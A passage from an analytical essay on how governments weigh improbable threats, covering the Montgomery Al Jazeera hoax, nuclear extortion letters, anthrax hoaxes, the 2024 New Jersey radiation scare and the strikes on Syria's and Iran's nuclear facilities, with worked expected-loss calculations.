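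Ridge and Roston disagree about how much other evidence supported the alert. Ridge said the analysis was a significant factor in raising the alert but not the only one, and cited intelligence chatter. Roston later wrote that chatter had not increased. Montgomery may therefore deserve less blame for the alert than for the cancelled flights, whose flight numbers came from his output.

The officials' defence is a good one for grounding planes. Suppose, using invented figures, that cancelling 30 flights costs 30 million dollars and halves the risk of an attack that would cost 100 billion. The break-even probability is 30 million divided by 50 billion, or 0.06%, so an official could think the warning was almost certainly nonsense and still reasonably cancel the flights. But this holds only while checking the warning is impossible or too slow, and it doesn't justify anything more drastic. James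 Bamford, a writer on intelligence, told Myers and Roston that the CIA was right to consider the theory, but that officials have to judge intelligence against what they plan to do about it.

A former senior CIA official told Risen about a White House meeting in the week after Christmas that included a "brief but serious discussion" of shooting down airliners over the Atlantic. Risen and a colleague had reported the same idea in the New York Times in 2011, citing a former senior intelligence official who had attended such a meeting. The two officials may well be the same man, so the story rests on one unnamed witness, or at most two. Daub (2014), in *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA*, repeats it on Risen's authority. Risen's book also claims that the hoax "nearly convinced" the administration to give the order, but a brief discussion is not enough evidence for that.

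If officials did discuss shooting down a suspect flight, the one percent doctrine would have been a terrible guide. Suppose an airliner carries 250 people and, if hijacked, will kill all of them and 3,000 people on the ground. At a 1% probability of hijacking, shooting it down saves 30 lives on average and kills about 248 people who would otherwise have landed safely. The break-even probability is about 7.7%. An official who treats the 1% as a certainty would expect to save 3,000 people and kill no one who would otherwise have survived. The government could also stop a suspect flight from taking off, which would remove most of the danger without killing anyone.

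### The French test

Many of the cancelled flights were French. Air France flights 68 and 70 were cancelled repeatedly, and the French government wanted to know why. The CIA eventually had to tell French intelligence where the warnings came from.

French officials brought in a technology firm. According to Contreras's summary of Risen's account, the firm tried to reverse-engineer the technology and concluded that the broadcasts contained too few pixels to hold hidden bar codes or unseen numbers. A television picture cannot show a detail smaller than one pixel, and a bar code needs enough pixels to separate its bars, so no software could find one in a picture that is too coarse.

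The French engineers showed that the hiding place was too small for the kind of message that Montgomery described. This was much stronger evidence than a clean inspection in Iraq, where the inspectors might have looked in the wrong place. But the finding applied only to that kind of message, since people can hide data in television pictures by other means. Myers and Roston note that networks commonly put digital watermarks in their own broadcasts.

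Accounts differ on what the firm had to work with. Daub reports that the French obtained Montgomery's software and gave it to the engineers. Roston writes that the CIA and the French jointly hired the firm to find or re-create the codes in the transmission, and that Montgomery never explained his method. Either way, the engineers knew what they were supposed to find and could examine the pictures. Al Jazeera had broadcast them to millions, so any competent laboratory could have done the test in December if the CIA had told it about the claim.

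The engineers also had no contract that depended on finding messages. The French government did have a stake in the answer, but it had reason to want the truth because either mistake would hurt it. A false alarm would keep its planes grounded, and a false reassurance could kill its citizens.

### Montgomery's denials and the public record

Ridge and Townsend both acknowledged that the warning was wrong. John Brennan, who in 2003 ran the centre that distributed intelligence on terrorist threats, said in a written answer during his 2013 nomination to lead the CIA that Montgomery's technology "was determined not to be a source of accurate information". The accounts of what Tenet told Bush, the talk of shooting down planes and the details of the French test come mainly from Roston's and Risen's reporting, much of it based on unnamed former officials.

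Montgomery denies that he sold fraudulent technology. He says the CIA came to him in late 2003 and asked him to analyse Al Jazeera, and that he followed orders. If so, the agency bears more of the blame, because it had told a contractor what it hoped he would find. He also argues that the government's secrecy about his work proves the work was important. In sworn testimony quoted in FindLaw's *Montgomery v. Risen*, he said his software still worked and had predicted real terrorist incidents.

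He never produced the software. In an earlier lawsuit in Nevada, a court fined him $2,500 a day for refusing to hand it over, and he settled without doing so. When Risen's lawyers asked for it, he first objected that it was confidential, then said he had given his only copy to the FBI, and later said he did not believe he had. The CIA searched for a copy and could not find one.

Contreras ruled for Risen in 2016, and an appeals court upheld the decision the following year. Montgomery had to prove that Risen's statements were false, and the appeals court found that he had offered virtually no evidence that the software worked, though it did not find that he had committed fraud. According to Roston, an FBI investigation of Montgomery had also produced no result after a judge ruled against the bureau's searches.

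### Contracts after the exposure

The CIA stopped believing in the bar codes in 2004, but other agencies went on paying Montgomery's companies. That year the military's Special Operations Command gave eTreppid a no-bid $30 million contract for video compression and target-recognition software. In January 2009 a later company, Blxware, won a $3 million Air Force contract. Roston told Democracy Now! that the Al Jazeera technology was clearly part of that contract. The Air Force called the results of its evaluation "inconclusive".

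Wang (2011), in *After spending on dubious technology, U.S. invokes state secrets*, puts the total at at least 20 million dollars, and Roston puts it at 30 to 40 million. Not all of this money was for decoding Al Jazeera. Montgomery and his new backer pitched the technology to one of Vice President Cheney's aides in July 2006, but even by Montgomery's own account she was unimpressed, and Cheney's office turned him down.

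Risen attributes the later contracts to the CIA being too embarrassed to tell the Pentagon much about what had happened. Harper's *Code Orange* argues that classification itself helped Montgomery win more work, and the sequence of events supports this. The CIA had kept his name secret to protect a valuable source, and that secrecy later kept his next customers from learning that the source had proved worthless.

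Secrecy also protected the government. When Montgomery and his former partner sued each other, John Negroponte, then Director of National Intelligence, invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court. He warned of possible "exceptionally grave" damage to national security. Wang adds that the government did not try to recover its money or penalise Montgomery.

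### Selling to a low threshold

A low standard of proof makes warnings much easier to sell. A contractor has to convince an official who acts only on probable threats that an attack is more likely than not, but if the official acts at one percent, the contractor only has to keep him from dismissing the warning. Ridge did not put a number on his doubts, but he acted because he could not dismiss the warning. He also took its strangeness as a reason for concern, which is sensible for planners who overlook unfamiliar threats but also helps anyone who invents one.

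How much an alarm should count depends on how often the same source would raise it if nothing were wrong. Suppose an official puts the chance of an attack at 0.1%. If a source raises the alarm in 90% of cases where there is a plot and 9% of cases where there isn't, its warning should raise his estimate to about 1%, enough to trigger the doctrine. If it raises the alarm 90% of the time in both cases, his estimate should stay at 0.1%. Montgomery's company had a financial reason to raise alarms whether or not there was a plot, because nobody would pay the asking price for technology that found only ordinary news in Al Jazeera's broadcasts. His partner later said he had asked 100 million dollars for the technology. Curveball, an earlier source, also had a motive of his own.

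Even an honest supplier could have made the mistake. Schneier points out that anyone who looks at enough noise will find a signal by chance. There are 67,600 possible combinations of two letters and two digits. If 30 of them match transatlantic flights, 10,000 combinations printed at random by a program will include about four of those flights.

The CIA could have guarded against both fraud and chance with a blind test. It could have given Montgomery unlabelled recordings, some from Al Jazeera and some from a channel that nobody suspected, and checked whether he found target coordinates in both. The agency would have had to run the test itself, because former employees accused Montgomery of rigging his own demonstrations. In demonstrations for the military, he carried a toy bazooka behind eTreppid's offices while his software appeared to pick it out on a screen. A former employee, Jim Bauder,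 told Roston that he had made the box marking the bazooka appear by pressing the space bar when he heard a tone on his phone. Another told the FBI that he had helped to fake as many as 40 demonstrations. Montgomery says that his former employees lied and that an Air Force report verified the tests.

The argument for secrecy in December 2003 was serious. If the codes had been real, al-Qaeda would have abandoned them as soon as it learned that the CIA could read them. But a blind test takes only a few people, and the French examination took only a few, so the CIA could have let a small outside team check the claim in secret.

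## Nuclear extortion letters and anthrax hoaxes

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston unless someone left $200,000 at a specified place. There was no bomb. American officials have since faced hundreds of similar threats, first nuclear and later biological, and nearly all have been false. Because the threats were so frequent, officials needed a response they could use repeatedly.

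### The Boston letter

William Chambers, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had to assemble a team and search the city. The scientists and their equipment landed at different airports. According to an article by two nuclear security officials in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), the team lacked the power drills needed to fit radiation detectors into their rented vans. That November the Atomic Energy Commission made its Nevada office responsible for future searches, and the office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST). Its members kept their ordinary jobs, mostly at the weapons laboratories, and left them only for exercises and emergencies.

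Orlando, Florida, received such a threat before Boston did. Cameron Reed, a physicist who has written about the team's history, begins his account in 1970, when Orlando's mayor found a note on his windscreen, typed in red. The writer claimed to have hidden a uranium bomb in the city and demanded money and safe passage out of the country. A second, handwritten note included a return address and a drawing of the bomb that an expert considered roughly accurate. The house was abandoned, but neighbours told the police about a boy who came to mow the lawn. The boy was 14, and his handwriting matched the note.

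### How the laboratories judge a threat

Sending a team to look for every claimed bomb would have been expensive and mostly pointless. In 1977 the government brought together specialists from two weapons laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, and from two research organisations to find a way of telling which threats deserved a search. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, reproduces a later report from this project on how to analyse the style of threatening messages. In 1978 Fred Jessen of Livermore set up a permanent programme for credibility assessment, which means judging whether a threatener could and would do what he says. Its analysts consider three things:

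- **Behavioural resolve:** whether the writer seems willing to carry out the threat.
- **Technical feasibility:** whether the weapon he describes could work, and whether he seems able to build it.
- **Operational practicality:** whether he could have obtained the materials, put the weapon where he says it is and carried out the rest of his plan.

Two teams assess each message and check each other's conclusions. The programme then advises officials whether to send anyone.

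The great majority of nuclear extortion threats never led to a search. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) reports that the team evaluated more than 100 extortion threats and incidents in that period and deployed for only a dozen. *Secret Unit*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times article, had already put the number of responses at 20, so the two counts probably use different definitions.

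Technical feasibility alone was a poor guide to whether a threat was real. A 14-year-old in Orlando could draw a passable bomb because the basic design was public. In 1975 someone threatened to destroy New York unless paid $30 million, and enclosed a drawing that impressed the government's scientists. The FBI left a fake ransom at the drop site, which cost little and might have drawn the extortionist out. Nobody collected it, and he never wrote again.

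The most serious case came in January 1979 at a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, that made nuclear reactor fuel. The manager found a letter and a vial of an unknown substance outside his office. The writer claimed to have stolen more than 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. He demanded $100,000 and threatened to send more vials to anti-nuclear groups and the press if he wasn't paid.

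The letter's writer was telling the truth, and the plant could confirm it by checking its stock. But low-enriched uranium contains too little uranium-235 to make a nuclear explosion, so the main danger was embarrassment. The FBI sent the letter to Murray Miron, a specialist in the psychology of language at Syracuse University. He worked with NEST's scientists on a profile of the writer, which described someone without technical training who probably worked at the plant. The FBI soon arrested an employee, who led investigators to the cans in a nearby field.

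The vial was much better evidence than a drawing that anyone could copy, because very few people can send uranium. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people claim to have nuclear material and ten of them do. If eight of the ten send a sample as proof and the 990 bluffers have none to send, 992 letters arrive without a sample, and only two of those are genuine. A missing sample therefore lowers the probability that a claim is genuine from 1% to about 0.2%.

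An extortionist with a real weapon usually has good reason to prove that he has it. In August 1980 an extortionist left a bomb containing almost half a ton of dynamite in a casino near Lake Tahoe, with a note demanding $3 million and warning that nobody could disarm it. Technicians X-rayed the box, saw how elaborate it was and evacuated the area. They tried to cut the detonators off from the dynamite with an explosive charge, but the bomb went off and wrecked much of the building. No one was hurt. The bomb was conventional, but it made NEST's leaders worry about finding a nuclear one with similar booby traps.

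### What the record says about the next letter

By 2012, Reed had counted some 350 domestic nuclear threats since 1970. Virtually all were hoaxes, and none led to a nuclear bomb. If one threat in a hundred had been real, the chance of seeing 350 threats without a bomb would have been only about 3%. The true rate is probably below the one percent doctrine's threshold, so the doctrine, taken literally, would not require an official to respond to a typical letter.

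Under the expected-loss rule, NEST should have searched far more often than it did, because a search costs so little compared with the loss it could prevent. Suppose a small search costs 1 million dollars and has a one in ten chance of finding a real bomb in time. If the bomb would otherwise cause the 10-trillion-dollar loss used earlier, searching saves 1 trillion dollars on average when the threat is real. The search is then worth its cost unless assessors can be confident that the probability of a real bomb is below one in a million.

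The team had reasonable grounds not to search after every letter. It had few specialists, and any who were sent to investigate a hoax in one city would be unavailable if there were a real bomb in another. Frequent searches might also have encouraged more letters. But nobody can reliably distinguish odds of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand, so the decision not to search must often have depended on judgment that no calculation could support.

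The average is also a poor guide to an unusual letter. If a letter came with a vial of bomb-grade uranium, an assessor would be foolish to dismiss the threat because 350 others were hoaxes.

### The Dragonfire report

In October 2001 an agent code-named Dragonfire reported that terrorists had obtained a ten-kiloton nuclear weapon from the Russian arsenal. Time broke the story the following March and wrote that the terrorists reportedly planned to smuggle the weapon into New York. The intelligence agencies rated the agent's reliability as "undetermined", but a Russian general had separately said he thought his forces were missing a weapon of that size. Time estimated that such a bomb would kill about 100,000 people in lower Manhattan.

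Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, gives a more alarming account in YaleGlobal Online's *Time to Bury a Dangerous Legacy*. He writes that Tenet told Bush on 11 October that the bomb was already in New York. Bush feared there might be another in Washington and ordered Cheney to a secret site, where Cheney stayed for weeks with several hundred federal employees. If Allison is right, Cheney had already relocated because of one unverifiable nuclear threat when he heard about the Pakistani scientists in November.

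NEST searched New York without the knowledge of the mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, his police department or even senior FBI officials. The police commissioner, Bernard Kerik, later called the secrecy "appalling" (McFadden, *Tip on Nuclear Attack Risk Was Kept from New Yorkers*). His officers knew the city and could have helped to search it. The White House replied that it would work with local officials on any "credible and specific" threat. An unnamed official added that intelligence chiefs dealt with dozens of warnings a day, most of them false.

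It is easier to defend the secrecy as a way to avoid an evacuation than to defend excluding the police, since telling a few senior officers would have cost almost nothing. Suppose evacuating New York cost 50 billion dollars, including deaths on the roads and among hospital patients, and would prevent half of the 10-trillion-dollar loss. The evacuation would break even at a probability of 1%, ten thousand times the break-even probability for the small search. An official who believed that Dragonfire was very probably wrong could therefore reasonably order a search and decide against an evacuation.

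Dragonfire's report was also harder to assess than an extortion letter because investigators had no message, drawing or demand from the terrorists to analyse. They had only an informant's word and the general's suspicion, which might have been correct even if the bomb was nowhere near New York.

According to Mcfadden's source, officials decided after weeks of investigation that the report was false. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, using declassified details, reports that the search operation, called Radiant Angel, continued for almost four years. At first, vans with radiation detectors worked around the clock. Their crews listed more than 900 likely hiding places, such as storage units, warehouses and shipping companies, and started again when they reached the end of the list. They never found a reading that seriously worried them.

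When the country went on alert in December 2003, similar teams searched Washington, New York, Las Vegas and Los Angeles. HeraldNet's *Problems hamper officials' search for 'dirty bombs'* reports only one radiation spike, at a storage facility in Las Vegas. It came from a radium pellet made for treating cancer, which a homeless man had found three years earlier and kept in his pillow.

Allison argues that the government had no grounds "in science or logic" to dismiss Dragonfire's report. He supports this with questions from an earlier Los Angeles Times article, *Preventable Nightmare*, in which he asks whether Russia had such weapons, whether it could account for all of them, and whether al-Qaeda could have got one and smuggled it into a city. The answers show that the story was possible, but not how likely it was. A story that depends on several unlikely events can be possible at every step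 and still be very improbable.

Some experts did estimate the wider danger. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that there was a 20% chance each year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city. At that rate, the chance of no explosion in the next nineteen years would have been about 1.4%, yet none has happened. Allison's colleague Matthew Bunn estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism at 29% over ten years, which would leave about an even chance of two decades without an attack. The absence of an explosion is therefore strong evidence against Garwin's figure but hardly any against Bunn's. Both men had studied the subject seriously, yet a government that adopted Garwin's estimate would have been willing to pay several times as much for protection as one that adopted Bunn's.

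### Anthrax hoaxes and the 1999 guidance

Nuclear threats had arrived at a rate of several a year. In the late 1990s biological threats became far more common. The FBI's *Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999) and later evidence to Congress from Caruso, in *Testimony of J. T. Caruso, Deputy Assistant Director, Counterterrorism*, give the number of cases that the bureau opened involving weapons of mass destruction:

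| Year | All cases | Biological cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 37 | Not given |
| 1997 | 74 | 22 |
| 1998 | 181 | 112 |
| 1999 | 267 | 187 |
| 2000 | 257 | 115 |

An FBI spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that all 256 chemical and biological cases in the first eleven months of 1999 had been hoaxes.

Anthrax suited hoaxers because they could imitate it with almost any fine powder, whereas a nuclear extortionist without uranium had nothing convincing to put in an envelope. The powder would frighten whoever opened the letter, and only a laboratory could determine whether it was anthrax.

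On 30 October 1998, health clinics in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee received letters that supposedly contained anthrax. The CDC's *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management* reports that all three letters were harmless but that the responses differed. In Indianapolis, responders in full protective suits held all 31 people in the building for about three hours. They made everyone bag their clothes and belongings and wash with soap, water and dilute bleach, then sent them to hospitals for antibiotics, where some had to shower again. In Kentucky, only two people showered and took antibiotics, and officials decided that five others did not need to.

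Los Angeles had four threats in one week that December, and its officials reacted less strongly as the week went on. After a letter to a private business, they decontaminated 28 people and gave them antibiotics. When a caller claimed to have contaminated the ventilation of a government building, about 95 people took antibiotics but nobody had to wash at the scene. After a similar call about a federal building, officials sent at least 1,200 people home to shower and keep their clothes bagged until the tests came back. After the fourth threat, to an office building with about 200 occupants, they decided the caller was probably lying and only tested the air system.

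In February 1999 the CDC turned this experience into national guidance. The FBI would collect the letter or sample and get it to a laboratory, which would report results within 24 to 48 hours if possible. Health officials would take everyone's contact details and tell them which symptoms to watch for. Decontamination and preventive antibiotics would depend on whether the threat was credible, and the CDC noted that neither had been necessary in most of the recent hoaxes.

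This approach is workable for anthrax because the disease does not spread from person to person and symptoms usually take time to develop. They begin between two and 60 days after exposure, so a quick test can often give an answer before anyone falls ill, although one that takes 48 hours might be too slow for the earliest cases. With a claimed nuclear bomb, there is no similar delay between exposure and harm in which to test.

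The FBI disliked the word "hoax". Caruso told Congress that a powder someone claims is anthrax is not a hoax to the people in the room, and that nobody should take it lightly. He was right that they were afraid, but being detained for three hours and showered with bleach probably added to their fear.

### The real letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted real anthrax to news organisations and two senators, making 22 people ill, five of whom died. The attack came to light through a medical diagnosis rather than a credibility assessment. Health officials confirmed the first case, a man in Florida, on 4 October. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* (Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey, 2002) credits an alert local doctor, Larry Bush, who recognised the disease and called the county health department.

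CDC planning guidance had distinguished announced attacks, in which someone warns of an exposure, from covert ones, which doctors notice only when people fall ill. The September letters fell between the two, because the recovered ones carried threats and told the reader to take penicillin but did not mention anthrax. Investigators never found the letter that infected the Florida victim, so they had no message to assess.

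Even if analysts had seen the September letters at once, they might well have dismissed them, because the writer made no demand, showed no technical knowledge and misspelt penicillin. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the writer was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army laboratory that had tested the 1998 hoax letters. Ivins had killed himself in 2008 and never stood trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the FBI's case. If the bureau was right, Ivins misspelt the word to hide his expertise. An expert who wants to kill people, and does not care whether they believe him first, can make a real threat look like a hoax.

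Testing the powder would have exposed the sender whatever he wrote. When an aide to Senator Tom Daschle opened a letter on 15 October that did claim to contain anthrax, responders tested it and gave the staff antibiotics straight away, and none of them developed the disease. Officials did not treat workers at the Washington sorting centre that had handled the letter, because they believed a sealed envelope would not leak. Two of those workers died. The proportionate response failed because officials misjudged who was at risk.

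The real letters also prompted many hoax letters and thousands of calls about spilled sugar, talcum powder and other harmless substances. By 20 December, according to the FBI (2001), prosecutors had charged about 40 people over hoaxes and threats, and the investigations were putting a "severe strain" on the police and health services.

This flood of reports made each one less likely to be genuine just when the danger was greatest. Suppose 5 of 5,000 reports involved real letters, a rate of 0.1%, and each real letter would do $10 million of harm if nobody acted. A $1,000 laboratory test would break even if 0.01% of reports were real, provided the result came in time to prevent the harm. Closing a building and decontaminating everyone in it, at a cost of $100,000, would break even only if 1% were real. The government should therefore test every powder but wait for a positive result, or some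 other reason for concern, before closing buildings.

Threats between states have the same low base rate. Media reports suggested that Russian leaders had made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024, during the war in Ukraine. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that most did not deserve to be taken seriously, but that at least one episode, in the autumn of 2022, did. Russia has the weapons, so the only uncertainty is whether it would use them. Perkovich looks at whether threats come with changes in the readiness of nuclear forces, which are harder to fake than a speech.

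### The New Jersey scare of 2024

In December 2024 many people in New Jersey and New York reported mysterious drones at night. On 13 December the head of a drone company suggested in a video that the drones might be looking for a stray Soviet nuclear weapon. He said an unnamed source had told him that one was on its way to the United States. Millions of people watched the video after the podcaster Joe Rogan and others shared it, although nobody had made a threat.

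An online map of radiation levels made the story convincing. Zero Day's *Anatomy of a Nuclear Scare* explains that GQ Electronics, a company that sells Geiger counters, let customers upload readings to the map but did not check that they came from a real device. Normal readings are between about 5 and 60 counts per minute. By mid-December, the map showed readings that unknown people had made up, including 1,048 in the Bronx, 90,210 near Trump Tower and 178,173 in Utica.

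Commentators took the readings as independent support for the rumour. On 16 December Gordon Chang, a writer on China, told interviewers that the spikes suggested the drones were looking for a hidden nuclear weapon, and that this was not "just wild speculation". But the drone stories may have prompted the fake readings, in which case the readings could not confirm the stories. Publicly available data from official monitors showed no spikes. GQ removed the false data and temporarily stopped uploads. A post on its users' forum announced this on 18 December, and talk of the spikes began to fade only after that.

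Checking an official source would have been enough in New Jersey, but it might not always be enough. When Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear plant in February 2022, an official monitoring site showed sharp rises in radiation nearby. Nuclear experts and the Ukrainian government believed the readings and attributed them to military vehicles stirring up contaminated soil. Months later, the security researcher Ruben Santamarta examined the data and found patterns suggesting that someone had manipulated it.

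## Syria in 2007 and Iran from 2025: real facilities, uncertain purpose

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American intelligence agencies were certain was a nuclear reactor. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed plants where Iran had been enriching uranium under international inspection. These cases are harder for critics of the doctrine than Iraq, because the facilities existed. Outsiders could not verify what Syria and Iran meant to do with them, and both governments denied wanting a weapon.

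### The reactor at Al Kibar

In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), unnamed officials told reporters that American intelligence had traced dealings between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists back to about 1997. In 2005, reports pointed to the Dayr az Zawr region in eastern Syria, where satellite pictures showed a large building near the Euphrates, at a site analysts called Al Kibar. The building had no visible cooling system or heavy power supply, so the analysts could not tell what it was for.

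Photographs from inside the building answered that question in the spring of 2007. According to Cheney's memoir, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Meir Dagan, brought them to the White House. They showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel and tubes for fuel and control rods arranged like those at Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium for bombs. Israel had an interest in alarming the Americans, but the analysts checked the pictures independently by matching the windows, doors and holes in the walls to their own satellite images. The CIA had neglected this sort of check with Dennis Montgomery.

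The reactor had no power lines to carry electricity away and was poorly suited to research. The Syrians had also disguised its outline with false walls and a false roof. The officials could think of no use for it except making plutonium. They told Bush they had high confidence that it was a reactor, medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme.

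The officials believed that the reactor was for weapons, even though they had assigned that conclusion "low confidence." They explained that the confidence levels described how much evidence they had for each conclusion. They had inferred the reactor's purpose by ruling out the alternatives, and had found no work on a warhead. Syria would also have needed a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, but the officials had found none near Al Kibar. One official agreed with a reporter that the project made no sense without one. In public, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) claimed "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

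Probability and confidence are therefore different. One analyst might put the chance of a weapons programme at 80% because he has seen warhead drawings, and another might reach 80% only by ruling out other explanations. If they have to decide today, both estimates justify the same response. But the second analyst has more reason to wait for evidence if he can, because his estimate is more likely to change.

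By August 2007 waiting had become risky, because bombing the reactor after it started could have scattered radioactive material. Syria had finished the pipes that would bring cooling water from the Euphrates, and the officials thought the reactor could start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely first.

### Cheney's argument and Bush's refusal

Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. In his 2011 memoir, he recalled telling the National Security Council that a strike would make the region safer and show that the United States was serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Bush then asked whether anyone agreed with the vice president, and nobody raised a hand. Cheney thought the false intelligence about Iraq had made his colleagues cautious.

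Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had also asked Bush to bomb the site. Bush wrote in his memoir that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. He preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. An administration official said at the 2008 briefing that the aim was to have the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled before it ran. Israel considered the reactor a threat to its existence and attacked without asking for American approval.

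If extended from terrorists to hostile states, the one percent doctrine would have supported Cheney's position, since any reasonable estimate would put the chance that the reactor was for weapons far above 1%. But his recorded arguments did not depend on a small probability, because nobody in the room seriously doubted that the reactor was real.

A demand for proof could have supported either side. The agencies had proved that Syria was building a reactor, which was enough for Olmert, but not that it had a weapons programme, which was the proof Bush required. That proof might not have emerged until Syria built a reprocessing plant or began designing a warhead, and Syria could have hidden either more easily than a reactor.

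The expected-loss rule requires comparing a strike with diplomacy as well as with doing nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reactor meant for weapons would eventually cause 500 billion dollars of harm on average. A strike would remove 80% of that harm but carry a 5% chance of a 400-billion-dollar war, which adds an average cost of 20 billion. Diplomacy would remove 60% of the harm and cost 2 billion.

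| Probability that the reactor is for weapons | Average net saving from a strike | Average net saving from diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $13 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $28 billion |
| 18% | $52 billion | $52 billion |
| 80% | $300 billion | $238 billion |

The strike breaks even at a probability of 5%, but diplomacy is the better choice below 18%. If diplomacy worked as well as bombing, it would be better at every probability. Bush and Olmert could therefore have agreed about the reactor's purpose but disagreed about whether Syria, which had hidden it for six years, would give it up under pressure. Israel also had more to lose from a Syrian bomb, and the United States was already paying for a war in the region.

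### What followed the Israeli strike

Syria did not retaliate. Israel said nothing officially until 2018, and American officials kept quiet for seven months because they feared public confirmation would pressure Syria to respond. The Syrians blew up the ruins on 10 October 2007, buried what was left and put a new building on top.

Syria also denied that the building had been a reactor. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israel's munitions, which the agency thought unlikely. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, the agency had "serious concern" about Syria's refusal to engage substantively after that visit.

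The agency gave its assessment in May 2011 in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2011). Its director general, Yukiya Amano, told the governing board that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared (UN News, *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says*, 2011). The board then referred Syria to the Security Council. The assessment supported the American judgment that the building was a reactor, but left open whether it was part of a weapons programme. The agency acknowledged the following year that it still could not assess three other Syrian sites (IAEA, 2012).

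The strike is probably the best example of early force working. It was brief and no war followed. In 2014 Islamic State captured much of the surrounding province, and it might have captured the reactor too if the reactor had still been standing. Removing that risk was a real benefit, though Israel could hardly have foreseen it in 2007. The lack of a war is weaker evidence that the risk of war was small, because peace was the likely outcome even if the risk was substantial. The chance of avoiding war would have been 95% if the risk was 5%, and still 75% if the risk was 25%.

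### What inspectors knew about Iran

Iran's programme was much larger than Syria's, and outsiders knew far more about it. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits from 2019. By June 2025, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in three declared plants and an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

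The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. Weapons usually need about 90%, but most of the enrichment is already done by 60%. Natural uranium contains seven uranium-235 atoms in every 1,000. Ignoring losses, a plant reaches 60% by removing about 988 of the other 993 atoms, and must then remove only about four more to reach 90%.

Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, estimated that the stockpile could supply as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb, according to Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. AFP's *Report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) reports that the stockpile grew by 133.8 kilograms between February and May, or about three bombs' worth on Grossi's estimate.

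American agencies did not think Iran had decided to use this material for a weapon. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building one. But she also called its uranium stockpile unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons (Gandhi, *Iran not pursuing nukes, but uranium stockpile at its highest, says Gabbard*).

Supporters of a strike could accept her assessment and still want to act, because intentions can change much faster than capabilities. Iran had spent years building its centrifuges, but its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could have ordered a bomb in one meeting, and foreign agencies might not have found out. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, went further when he announced the attack, saying that Iran had taken new steps towards a weapon and could have one within a year or even a few months. Trump said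 that he did not care what Gabbard had told the Senate and that Iran had been very close to having a weapon.

The best reason to wait was that inspectors were still there. They inspected almost daily before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, so they had a good chance of noticing if Iran moved the uranium or began enriching it further. But Iran had removed their surveillance equipment in 2022, and they no longer knew how many centrifuges it had made, so they could not rule out a secret plant. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel attacked that morning and the inspectors never went.

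### The strikes of June 2025

The United States joined the campaign on 22 June and bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting ended two days later. It had killed about a thousand people in Iran and around 30 in Israel.

Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a preliminary report, which leaked within days, that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the damage was extensive at Natanz and probably very significant at Fordow.

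The dispute was partly about what counted as the programme. The bombs could have wrecked the plants but left the uranium intact in tunnels. If so, Iran had lost much of its ability to enrich uranium but kept the uranium on which it had already done most of the enrichment work.

Nobody could check, because the inspectors had left for their safety and Iran suspended cooperation on 2 July. In September Iran agreed to let them back into some undamaged sites, but it stopped implementing the agreement after European governments restored United Nations sanctions. Before the attacks, the agency had known roughly how much uranium Iran had and where it was, and the main uncertainty was what Iran intended. Afterwards, governments were uncertain about the uranium as well as Iran's intentions.

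### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, according to Time (2026). For a Senate hearing on 18 March, Gabbard and her office gave three different descriptions of what Iran had been doing before the war:

- Her written testimony stated that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it.
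- In the speech she gave, Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, said that Iran "was trying to recover" from the damage.
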